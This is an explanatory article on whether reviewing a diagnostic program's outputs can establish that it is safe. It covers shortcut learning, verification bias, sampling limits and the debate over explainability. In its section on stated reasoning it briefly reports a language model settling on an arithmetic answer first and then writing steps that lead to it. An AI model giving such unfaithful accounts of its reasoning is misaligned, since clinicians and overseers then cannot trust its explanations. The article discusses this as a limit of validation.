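# Can clinicians verify a diagnostic program by reviewing its outputs?

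## Two ways to check a diagnostic program

A diagnostic program is software that takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory values or an X-ray, and returns a conclusion about what the patient has or probably has. Before a hospital relies on one, someone has to decide whether it works. Clinicians often decide by output review, in which they read a sample of the program's conclusions and judge whether they agree with them, without examining how the program works. The other way is inspection of the workings, which means examining the program's rules or formula, the outcome its developers trained it to predict, or its internal computation.

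Suppose a clinic buys a program that reads chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Two of the clinic's doctors run it on 200 X-rays from a nearby hospital's archive and agree with its diagnosis in 194 cases. The concordance rate, the share of cases in which program and clinician agree, is 97%, so the clinic starts using the program.

The 194 agreements are evidence of how often the program is right on X-rays like those 200. They are much weaker evidence of why it is right, since its output could depend on the edge of the collapsed lung or on something else in the picture. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, says, "Performance metrics assess outcomes, not reasoning." The clinic also needs to know whether the program will stay right on its own patients, next year, and after it replaces its X-ray machine, and the agreements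 are much weaker evidence of that too.

### Measuring how often a program is right

To count a program's errors, one must know each patient's true condition. The reference standard is the best available way to establish it, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour or later follow-up for a disease whose signs appear slowly. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists "gold standard" and "ground truth" as synonyms for "reference standard" in its glossary of digital health terms. Both terms imply more certainty than the reference standard provides. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, advise treating a gold standard as only the best measurement that experts currently agree on.

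A CT scan can confirm whether a lung has collapsed. The table lists eight invented patients from the hospital's archive. The program scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 and flags a collapse at 50 or above. The last column gives its score on an X-ray taken when the patient arrived, before anyone had put in a chest drain (a tube that lets trapped air out). Patients D to H never had a drain, so their two X-rays are the same.

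| Patient | CT scan (reference standard) | Doctor's reading of the X-ray | Drain visible | Program's score | Score on arrival X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | collapsed | collapsed | yes | 95 | 30 |
| B | collapsed | collapsed | yes | 91 | 20 |
| C | collapsed | collapsed | yes | 88 | 12 |
| D | collapsed | normal | no | 35 | 35 |
| E | normal | normal | no | 40 | 40 |
| F | normal | normal | no | 22 | 22 |
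| G | normal | normal | no | 15 | 15 |
| H | normal | normal | no | 10 | 10 |

On the archive X-rays, the doctor and the program agree about all eight patients, a concordance rate of 100%. But patient D has a small collapse that both missed. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the program flags, is therefore 3 out of 4, or 75%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 4 out of 4, or 100%. Both figures depend on the threshold. If the clinic lowered it to 35, the program would catch D but also wrongly flag E. Sensitivity would rise to 100% and specificity would fall to 75%.

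The AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient has the higher score. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs here, and only D and E are ranked in the wrong order, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a program can have a high AUC and still fail in practice. If the developers halved every score, the AUC would still be 0.94, but the program would flag nobody at a threshold of 50.

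Every patient with a high score has a chest drain, which doctors put in because they already know that the lung has collapsed. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the test data for reasons unrelated to the disease itself. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, real pneumothorax models have relied on chest drains, and models for pneumonia and COVID-19 have relied on signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine or a particular institution.

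Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, looked for such cues by covering the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and having neural networks classify what remained. Every network they trained on PadChest, a large Spanish collection, still achieved an AUC above chance, so the rest of the image contains usable cues. This result does not establish how heavily a network relies on those cues when the lungs are visible. Some cues are also hard to see. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which vary with the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts. A doctor reviewing outputs would have no reason to notice them.

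The last column of the table shows the program's results when the clinic uses it on people who have just arrived, none of whom has a drain yet. Sensitivity drops from 75% to zero, and the AUC drops to 9/16, or 0.56, close to guessing. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a program was tested on and the cases it is later used on. Shifts can also happen over time as patients, diseases and methods of collecting data change, which the FDA calls data drift. A shift can do harm even if the program doesn't rely on a shortcut, for instance when a new scanner produces images unlike those in the training data.

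The obvious remedy is external validation, which means testing the program on patients from places or times not used to build it. This catches many failures. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that COVID-19 programs that appeared accurate failed in new hospitals. They also warned that testing on external data does not ensure that a program relies on signs of the disease. For example, a program that relies on drains will still do well at a second hospital if that hospital also X-rays most of its patients after treatment.

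### What there is to inspect in four kinds of program

How much inspection can add depends on what sort of program the clinic has bought.

Experts write the logic of a rule-based program by hand. For example, a rule might advise an immediate X-ray if the patient's oxygen saturation is below 92% and breath sounds are missing on one side. A doctor can read this rule and object to it before the program is used on any patient. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) lists code inspections and walkthroughs, in which reviewers go through a program step by step, alongside ordinary testing, and warns that testing alone typically cannot establish that software is complete and correct. Large rule sets are harder to review, and a defect in a branch of the program that few patients trigger can go unnoticed until long after release. One review is also not enough, because later changes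 can introduce new defects. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 to software failures, of which 192 were caused by defects introduced by changes after the first release.

A risk score with a visible formula adds up points or weighted measurements. The FDA glossary describes one for heart failure that combines age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a history of cardiovascular disease. An inspector can calculate a patient's score by hand, ask whether each weight is plausible and notice what the formula leaves out. But the inspector can't tell from the formula alone which patients the developers fitted it to, or which outcome they fitted it to predict. If "heart failure" were defined as a hospital admission with that diagnosis on the record, for example, the score would partly predict who gets to a hospital, so the inspector has to ask for the training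 target as well as the weights.

An image network is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to combinations of these. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the connections until the outputs come close to the labels on a large set of images. The developers can print every number in the finished network, but the printout is of little use to a doctor. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring point out in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) that a diagnostic model often contains millions of weighted parameters, far more than a person can hold in mind. They borrow a distinction between two kinds of opacity: experts cannot generally say how the training data led to these parameters (training opacity) or why a given input leads to a given output (inference opacity). Inspectors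 can still examine the training images, the labels and the target, and they can alter an image and record how the output changes, as Sourget and colleagues did with their masks.

A language model is also a neural network, which developers train on very large collections of text. It can take a case history in ordinary words and write a diagnosis. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers can recover parts of these strategies. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a more legible replacement model that approximates the original and found in it a path from Dallas to Texas and from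 Texas to Austin. They then tested the path in the original model by replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is evidence about the model's workings because the researchers intervened and the output changed as they had predicted. Such evidence is hard to get, however. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism.

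If a diagnostic program uses a language model, the clinic may not know exactly what it has reviewed. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), tells manufacturers to consider that the outputs of such models can vary and can depend on the wording of the prompt. It also lists the risk that a supplier may change a general-purpose model inside a finished medical device. A clinic that has read 200 outputs needs to know whether the same model, with the same instructions, will write the next one.

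### Three things that people call "the reasoning"

A vendor that offers to show a clinic the program's reasoning could mean very different things. One is the program's workings, meaning whatever actually produced the output, such as the rule that fired, the sum of the points, or the computation inside the network.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a program's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The most common kind in radiology is the heat map, a coloured overlay on the image. *RoentMod*, a paper on shortcuts in chest X-ray models, explains that a typical version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed. Another method, LIME, hides parts of the image in turn and fits a simpler model to the changes in output. Such maps can expose a shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heat maps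 of correct diagnoses highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, and some also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the film. But a bright patch over the lower lung shows only the location, not what about that patch mattered or how. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend these methods, cite a finding that they can generate reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

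Stated reasoning is the explanation a language model writes before or with its answer, such as "the lung markings stop short of the chest wall, which suggests a pneumothorax". A doctor can check each claim in it against the X-ray, which is useful because a false claim is a warning. But the explanation comes from the same opaque computation as the diagnosis, so checking it is still output review. Separate evidence is needed to establish its faithfulness, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. In one arithmetic example in *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it.

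### Approving a program and checking a case

Verification, as the FDA uses the term, means checking whether each stage of software development meets its specified requirements, and validation means checking whether the specifications fit the user's needs and the intended use. If the specification requires the program to flag every score of 50 or more, and it does, the program passes verification. Validation would check whether a flag at 50 is useful to a walk-in clinic. Many engineers use the words interchangeably, and people outside engineering use them even more loosely. Below, "verify" covers both.

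The clinic's doctors checked the program's outputs on 200 X-rays to decide whether to approve its use on thousands they had not seen, and the size of the sample limits how much they can conclude. A doctor at the bedside instead checks one conclusion about one patient, whom she can examine, question and send for a CT scan. She can catch a kind of error that never occurred in the sample, without knowing how the program performs in general. Some programs do not allow this second check. The FDA glossary gives the example of an autonomous product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist, so the only check is the one made before approval.

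A clinic that approves a program on thin evidence because a doctor will check each result is relying on how doctors behave when they use the program. The review of 200 X-rays did not test this, because the two reviewers knew they were there to grade the program. IMDRF separates external validation of the model from clinical evaluation of the whole device, including its users and their workflow, and asks manufacturers to consider studying the human and the program as a team. The risks it names include verification fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. It adds that such risks may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing or early use.

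A bedside check also needs information that the program's output does not contain. Patient D has a collapsed lung. D's doctor is alert and reads the X-ray herself, but it looks normal to her and the program has cleared it. Unless something in the examination makes her order a CT scan, she will send D home.

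## How much a sample of correct outputs can prove

At best, the reviewers of a program's outputs find no serious error in any case they read. The program could still make errors on patients whose cases nobody read, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how common those errors could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program makes a serious error in a fraction p of all cases. If reviewers pick n cases at random, and an error in one case has no bearing on an error in another, then each case is free of error with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of error with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean review becomes. Statisticians usually put the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean review would happen only 5% of the time:

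(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far. They give the rule for samples of more than 30; smaller samples require the exact solution.

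Utah's test of automated prescription renewal included a review of 250 patients. If a review of that size finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/250, or 1.2%, which is about one patient in 80. An error that affects one patient in 500 would be absent from such a review 61% of the time, since 0.998^250 = 0.61.

| Cases reviewed, all clean | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n | Chance that a 1-in-500 error never appears |
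|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 98% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 61% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | practically zero |

The limit for a subgroup depends on the number of cases from that subgroup. If ten of the 250 patients were pregnant, the limit for pregnant patients is 26%. The other 240 clean cases lower that limit only if there is reason to think the program works equally well in both groups. A clinic that wants 20 subgroup limits to hold at once needs more cases, because each limit has a chance of being wrong. A simple correction replaces 3/n with about 6/n, which doubles the number of clean cases needed in every subgroup.

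A 95% limit of 1.2% means that if the error rate were any higher, fewer than one review in 20 would find no errors. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1.2%.

Most reviews find some errors. The doctors in the first example disagreed with the program on six of 200 X-rays. If the program was wrong about all six and right about the other 194, the same method puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 5.8%, nearly twice the observed 3%. A sample of this size may also be too small to show whether a program meets a standard. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests language models against current Australian clinical policy, with a pass mark of 95%. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, but the interval around that score runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the model may or may not meet the standard. If it kept scoring 92.7%, the test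 would need about 350 questions to show that it fails. Its score is also the highest of 28 models, which makes it more likely than the others to be high by luck. A hospital that reviews several programs and buys the top scorer risks overestimating that program's accuracy for the same reason.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer notices every serious error. Suppose she notices only a share s of them. Then the chance that a given case contains an error she notices is ps, and the chance of a clean review is (1 − ps)^n. The limit on p rises to about 3/(ns). If she catches half of the errors, 250 clean cases give a limit of 2.4%, the same as 125 cases with a perfect reviewer. If she catches a fifth, the limit is 6%. The accuracy of this limit depends on the estimate of s, which has to come from experiments on how often clinicians miss such errors.

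The share also varies with the kind of error. Almost any doctor would notice a program that diagnosed a collapsed lung from an X-ray of a knee. The doctor could not see Patient D's collapsed lung on the X-ray, so s is close to zero for errors like that one, and no number of cases would give a useful limit. *Artificial intelligence in pathology*, a paper on choosing programs for pathologists, argues for this reason that a program whose errors are obvious may be more useful than one that makes fewer errors.

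Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors would together catch 75% if their misses were unrelated. In practice they catch fewer, because some cases are harder than others, and a case that one doctor misreads is more likely to mislead the next. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem in programs that separate teams write to the same specification in the hope that one will be right when another is wrong. Experiments found that such programs fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because an input that one gets wrong is probably a difficult one. A CT scan is a better second check than another look at the same X-ray, because it doesn't depend on what the X-ray shows.

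### Missed disease among patients nobody checks

Doctors don't order a CT scan for everyone. Suppose the clinic runs its program on 1,000 new patients. The program flags 50 of them, and CT scans confirm a collapsed lung in 30. The clinic sends the other 950 home without a scan. The table lists four possibilities for what happened to them.

| Collapses missed among the 950 | True sensitivity | Sensitivity calculated from scanned patients |
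|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30/30 = 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 30/40 = 75% | 100% |
| 30 | 30/60 = 50% | 100% |
| 70 | 30/100 = 30% | 100% |

The clinic gave the reference standard only to patients the program flagged. The doctors can calculate that 60% of those patients had the disease, but they can't calculate the program's sensitivity, because they don't know how many of the patients sent home also had it. This is verification bias, an error that arises when a patient's chance of receiving the reference standard depends on the result of the test under study.

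Checking some of the unflagged patients for disease makes it possible to correct the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only people who had biopsies, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%. The correction assumes that people without biopsies have the same cancer rate as those with the same scan result who had one. That implies about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

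But the corrected figure depends on those five cancers. If the biopsies had found two, corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people with a true AUC of 0.75, in which 10% received the reference standard. In the middle 95% of the runs, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. They liken this precision to that of a study in which about 100 patients all received the reference standard. They also found the problem in a published study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have cut to 70%.

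Studies of diagnostic AI have the same gap. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screening examinations and named verification bias as the main limitation. Only seven of the studies had checked a cancer registry for the women with negative screens. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* reports that verification bias was the most frequent bias in research on thyroid nodules, because usually only patients who had surgery had a tissue diagnosis.

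The direct remedy is to check a random sample of the patients the program cleared. If the clinic scanned 100 of its 950 and found no collapse, the upper limit on missed disease in that group would be about 3%, or 28 people. Sensitivity could still be little better than 50%. Scanning all 950 would show how many cases the program missed, but it would expose several hundred apparently healthy people to radiation. Follow-up is easier on patients and can replace the scan for diseases that eventually become apparent. However, it is a different reference standard, and it would miss a small collapse that heals by itself.

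### The conditions behind the formula

The formula (1 − p)^n holds only under conditions that a real review can easily break.

Reviewers have to draw the cases at random from the patients on whom the clinic will use the program. The X-rays in the first example came from another hospital's archive, where many patients already had chest drains, so reviewers would learn little from even 30,000 of them about how well the program works on new arrivals. Littlewood and Strigini note that software reliability always depends on the environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

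The cases also have to be independent. If 250 X-rays come from 50 patients with five nearly identical images each, the program will tend to get all five right or all five wrong. The review then effectively contains closer to 50 cases, and the limit is nearer 6% than 1.2%. Cases that share a machine, a technician or a template for the written history can cause a milder version of the same problem.

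Reviewers must fix the number of cases in advance or use a method designed for stopping early. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, attaches both conditions to the same formula. A program that makes a serious error in one case out of 50 has less than a 1% chance of getting through a review of 250 cases without one. But if the reviewers restart the count after each error and stop when they reach 250 error-free cases in a row, the program is certain to pass eventually.

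A sample of correct outputs is evidence only about the version of the program that produced it. If the vendor corrects an error that the review found, the 249 clean cases came from the old version. Most corrections are improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad one can add a new fault of any size. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a correction is to run the new version for a long time without failure. In the FDA recall figures in the previous section, most software failures came from changes made after release, which suggests that this concern is justified.

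Finally, the patient population has to stay the same, but data drift means that it doesn't. A clinic can reduce this problem with silent deployment, which *TRIAGE* recommends as one form of testing before use. The program runs on the clinic's current patients but nobody sees its output, so it can be tested on relevant cases without affecting the patients' care. Those cases still become less relevant over time.

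### Why testing cannot certify very low failure rates

To support an error limit of 1 in 10,000, reviewers need to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors. At five minutes per case, that would take one doctor 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Safety engineers ran into this problem decades ago with aircraft and nuclear plants.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers black-box testing, in which testers supply inputs and check outputs without examining the software's internal structure. Clinicians do the medical equivalent when they review a diagnostic program's outputs. The paper uses the example of a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement will run for about 10 billion hours on average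 before failing. Testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli concede that a slow system can be tested faster than it is used. If a system receives one input a day in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. Diagnostic programs are slow in this sense, since each patient is one input and the computer can process thousands of stored X-rays overnight. But they add that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. In medicine, checking an answer requires a doctor or a CT scan.

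Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no opinion and watches a program run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀. So a clinic that knows only that a program's last 250 outputs were correct should give roughly even odds that the next 250 will all be correct.

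An observer with good reason to trust the program can conclude more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to deliberately pessimistic limits such as the rule of three, because they can mislead when people use them in later decisions, and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". If 20 hospitals have used a program for years with few errors, the clinic should take that into account. Littlewood and Strigini agree that prior knowledge belongs in the calculation, but doubt that there is often enough of it. They calculate that if a developer's method has succeeded in all n previous products, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure similarity between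 programs.

Finding and fixing errors during the test doesn't remove the obstacle either. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the testers corrected a fault after each failure. Reaching an average of 289 time units between failures required testing for 22 times that long, and reaching an average of 1,054 units required testing for 70 times that long. The multiple grew because the common faults appear first and the rarer ones take longer to find.

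Medical programs rarely need to meet the aircraft standard of one failure in a billion, and it would be unfair to require it of a program that reads chest X-rays. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable machine could reduce the risk. Testing a program that competes with doctors who miss one collapsed lung in 20 takes hundreds or a few thousand cases, which is feasible. Testing enough cases becomes difficult when an error is catastrophic and the program has many users. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a program used on a million patients would make 100 serious errors.

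One solution is to avoid making safety depend on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs greater reliability must get it from separate protection. In a clinic, that protection would be the doctor at the bedside, if she catches the program's errors.

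### Programs with equal scores and different behaviour

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but only for cases like those in the sample. Clinicians can't use it to distinguish between two programs that agree on all such cases but disagree on others. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found that developers can produce such programs unintentionally.

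Training usually starts from random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The versions had the same design and training images and differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied little on the standard test of 3,712 images, but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A smaller test set produces more variation by itself, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller size was unlikely to be the whole explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly accurate probabilities of disease for all four familiar camera types, but clearly different ones for the fifth.

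They repeated the experiment with ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions, and compared accuracy across skin types. The evidence here is weaker, and the researchers describe the whole analysis as exploratory. For one skin type, with 798 images, the versions differed in accuracy more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). For another type where accuracy had also looked uneven, chance could explain the differences (p = 0.29). Both experiments measured differences among versions that the standard test score did not reveal, but neither establishes that any version was unsafe.

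D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data like the training data. This problem is separate from the chest drain, a shortcut that training on the archive would reward. Here, a program that relies on the edge of the lung and a program that relies on something else can get the same score, and which one the developers get depends on chance. So when a vendor retrains a program, the new version can match the old one on every familiar test and still behave differently on a new scanner. The clinic's evidence about the old version doesn't apply to the new one, even if the vendor changed only the random seed.

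### Getting more from each case

The sums above assume that reviewers choose cases blindly. They can do much better if they have some idea where a program might fail.

One way to test the program is to change a single feature of a case and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. In the table of eight patients, A, B and C scored far lower on the X-rays without a drain. Three patients are far too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but they are enough to raise a serious suspicion that drains affect the score, while 30,000 archive cases with correct outputs would not. To confirm it, the clinic would have to rule out other differences between the paired images, for example by digitally removing the drain and changing nothing else.

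Stratified sampling means choosing a set number of cases from each group of interest. A clinic worried about pregnant patients can review 100 of them instead of the ten who turn up in a random sample of 250. If every output reviewed is correct, this lowers the upper limit on the error rate for pregnant patients from 26% to 3%. The clinic can also review equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, so that rare diagnoses are well represented. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* recommends this as cheap and efficient but warns that it biases sensitivity and specificity unless the calculation accounts for the sampling, so the clinic has to weight each group by its real share of patients.

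Adversarial sampling looks for the cases the program is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's patients are hard cases and almost all errors occur among them. If reviewers find no errors in 250 hard cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% for that group and 0.12% overall. Reaching the same overall limit with random cases would take 2,500 of them. The smaller sample is enough only if the program makes almost no errors on easy cases. If the reviewers are wrong about which patients are hard, the 0.12% limit is wrong too, and they would need a couple of thousand easy cases to discover this by sampling alone.

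Sequential sampling lets reviewers reject bad programs sooner. For example, a clinic can decide in advance to reject a program at its first serious error and to approve it only after 250 clean cases. It will then need 20 cases on average to reject a program that errs in 5% of cases, but still the full 250 to approve a good one. More elaborate methods allow a few errors or monitor many kinds of failure at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits on the probabilities of kinds of event that have not yet appeared, which can help reviewers decide when to stop sampling.

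All of these methods except the sequential one require a guess about what could go wrong, and inspecting the program's workings is a good source of guesses. It can't replace sampling, because inspection alone doesn't yield an error rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a mathematical proof that software meets its specification applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. A doctor might find a wrong oxygen threshold in a rule-based program, but to learn how many patients it would have harmed, she has to count those whose oxygen level is between the wrong threshold and the right one.

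## The argument over whether accuracy is enough

The clinic in the first example may never get a good account of how its X-ray program works. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether that matters once the program has passed proper tests. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines two positions. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque program's output only if she has an explanation of why the program produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the program has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices. Someone could reject both views because she thinks a clinician needs validation and, for example, information about how the developers built the program and for which patients, but not an explanation of each output.

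Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers published over six years and found no consensus on whether accuracy is enough, and no trend towards either side.

### The case for accuracy

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of the accuracy side. His argument, published in 2019, has roughly four premises:

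1. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. They are right to use such treatments when careful tests show a benefit.
3. Plausible explanations have led medicine astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this was false.
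4. If a hospital chooses a less accurate program because it is easier to understand, more patients will have a missed disease or an unnecessary test.

London concludes that nobody should require explanations of every medical program, and that careful testing matters more.

The mastectomy example is also an argument against output review. The surgeons agreed with one another, and a panel of them reading a sample of cases would probably have approved the operation. Only trials that measured patients' outcomes showed the mistake. The premise about less accurate programs is more open to dispute. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen reply that a more accurate program doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, because doctors respond differently to a program's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's.

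Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, begin with a problem for explanations. Suppose the clinic buys a second program to explain the first. It now needs a reason to believe the second program's account, and that program is opaque too. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for reasons to trust a program that don't depend on seeing inside it. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a program's results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They accept four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

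- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of, for example, a poor simplification;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgements and evaluations of specialists.

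Durán and Jongsma add transparency as a further indicator, but their paper is not quite consistent about whether it is required. In the abstract they say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, while in the text they call transparency necessary but not sufficient. They also leave open how it should combine with the other indicators. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that the merits of computational reliabilism were the commentators' most prominent concern.

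The argument about the second program is also weaker than it seems, because clinicians can trust an explanation method for the same reason they trust a diagnostic program, which is that it has passed tests. If a heat map attributes a diagnosis to the chest drain, the clinic can check this by erasing the drain from the image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, without understanding how the heat map works.

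Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the case for validation in a 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Holm reports that they value explanations for developing programs but oppose using them to justify individual decisions. One reason is what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map shows only a location, so the doctor has to guess what mattered there. She will probably assume it was what she would have looked for herself, so the map can seem to confirm her reading even when the program used something else. Ghassemi's research also suggests that explanations can make doctors trust a program too much, according to the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*.

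### What the defenders of accuracy require

None of these writers claims that a program is safe to use because clinicians agreed with a sample of its outputs. The table compares the clinic's review of 200 X-rays with the tests called for by London and by Ghassemi and her colleagues.

| What the defenders of accuracy require | What the clinic did |
|---|---|
| Compare outputs with the established truth | Compared them with two doctors' opinions |
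| Test on many different populations | Used one hospital's archive |
| Check that marginalised groups are not worse off | Counted no groups separately |
| Compare the program with the existing standard of care | Made no comparison |
| Show in prospective studies that patients benefit | Followed no patients |
| Limit use to the task that was tested | Tested archive X-rays, then used the program on new arrivals |
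| Keep auditing the program in use | Reviewed it once |

In Durán and Jongsma's terms, the clinic's review supplied some expert judgement and a weak form of validation, but no robustness analysis or history of use. Durán and Jongsma also give a reason to collect that history locally: the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

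Developers often skip this kind of validation too. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that only a few of the studies it examined tested their models on data from outside institutions. A hospital that cites London in support of a model without such testing does not yet have the evidence it needs.

### Drugs, scanners and intuition

Defenders of accuracy often compare opaque programs with other things in medicine that doctors use without understanding them.

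The comparison with drugs is right about what a trial can establish. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives lithium, so if those who receive it do better, that is evidence that lithium helped them, however it works. Similarly, a trial could show that a program helps patients.

The comparison between programs and drugs fails after the trial. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but a vendor can update a program, and even an unchanged program receives different inputs when a hospital buys a new camera. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that a program can perform worse even at another hospital in the same city. Drug trials have a milder form of this problem, since the patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a program's training data,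 as she would with the participants in a drug trial. That works for age or ethnicity, but it would work for chest drains or the contrast of an X-ray only if someone had already thought to record them.

Durán and Jongsma use the MRI scanner to argue that doctors can be responsible for using a machine they don't fully understand. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, also mention laboratory tests. The comparison with such tools is a good reply to anyone who thinks each doctor must personally understand her tools. But the scanner is opaque only to the doctor. Engineers know how it forms an image, can predict how it should depict a known object, and can look for the fault if the image is wrong. Nobody can do this for a large image network. Durán and Jongsma themselves cite a distinction between opacity due to technical illiteracy, which applies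 to both the scanner and the network, and opacity due to the scale and character of machine learning, which applies only to the network.

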